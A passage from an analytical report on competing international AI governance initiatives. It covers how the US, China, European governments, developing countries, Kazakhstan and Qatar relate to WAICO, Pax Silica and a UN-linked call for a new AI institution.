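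Helberg thinks groups such as the G7 and G20 were not built to manage an economy that AI is changing. He also objects to the compact's emphasis on "digital sovereignty", which he expects to make countries duplicate each other's investments. A smaller group of partners with complementary industries can move faster than 193 governments, but the countries left out still use AI and can still suffer from its accidents.

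The Chinese government sees exclusion as the main problem. Xi Jinping described WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reports that Chinese analysts contrast WAICO's open membership with American export controls and exclusive groups. The contrast has some basis, since any state can apply to WAICO. But China proposed the organisation, hosts it and was the first to ratify it, so other members have reason to check whether its council ever decides against Chinese interests.

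European governments have mostly avoided choosing between the UN and the United States. Denmark, speaking for the EU in 2025, expected the UN's new bodies to become a valuable tool, especially for developing countries. The European Commission joined Pax Silica in June 2026 to strengthen supply chains and coordination among "trusted allies and partners" (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Three months later, its president endorsed the call to explore a new institution. Finland and Norway, which led that call, also belong to Pax Silica (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit*). They may see no contradiction between buying chips through one group and seeking safety rules through another, but the United States, their partner in Pax Silica, has said it would reject the new institution.

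Poorer countries have prioritized access to AI and a say in its rules. In 2025 Iraq, speaking for China and the G77 group of developing countries, told the General Assembly that fair access to AI had to come with full participation in governing it, as Pan reports. WAICO offers those countries a vote, and the September call offers expertise. Kenya and South Africa signed both. Neither initiative has yet promised a specific amount of money or computing time, so it makes sense for a poorer government to join both and see which provides these resources.

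Kazakhstan and Qatar belong to both WAICO and Pax Silica, which weakens the picture of two rival blocs. Both are founding members of WAICO, according to kt.kz's *Kazakhstan Becomes Founding Member of Global AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Their governments have a reason to keep the two sets of rules compatible, but as medium-sized members they can do little if Washington or Beijing makes them choose.

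Whether the initiatives compete will depend on the subject. Training courses are complementary, because an official from Nairobi can attend one in Shanghai and another in Helsinki. The initiatives may come to compete over chips and cloud services if suppliers require buyers to avoid the other side's equipment. The first technical standard that WAICO adopts will be good evidence of whether they compete on standards. If the council endorses an existing ISO/IEC standard, it will extend a common rule to more countries, but if it writes a more lenient one on the same subject, it will give developers and governments a reason to forum shop.
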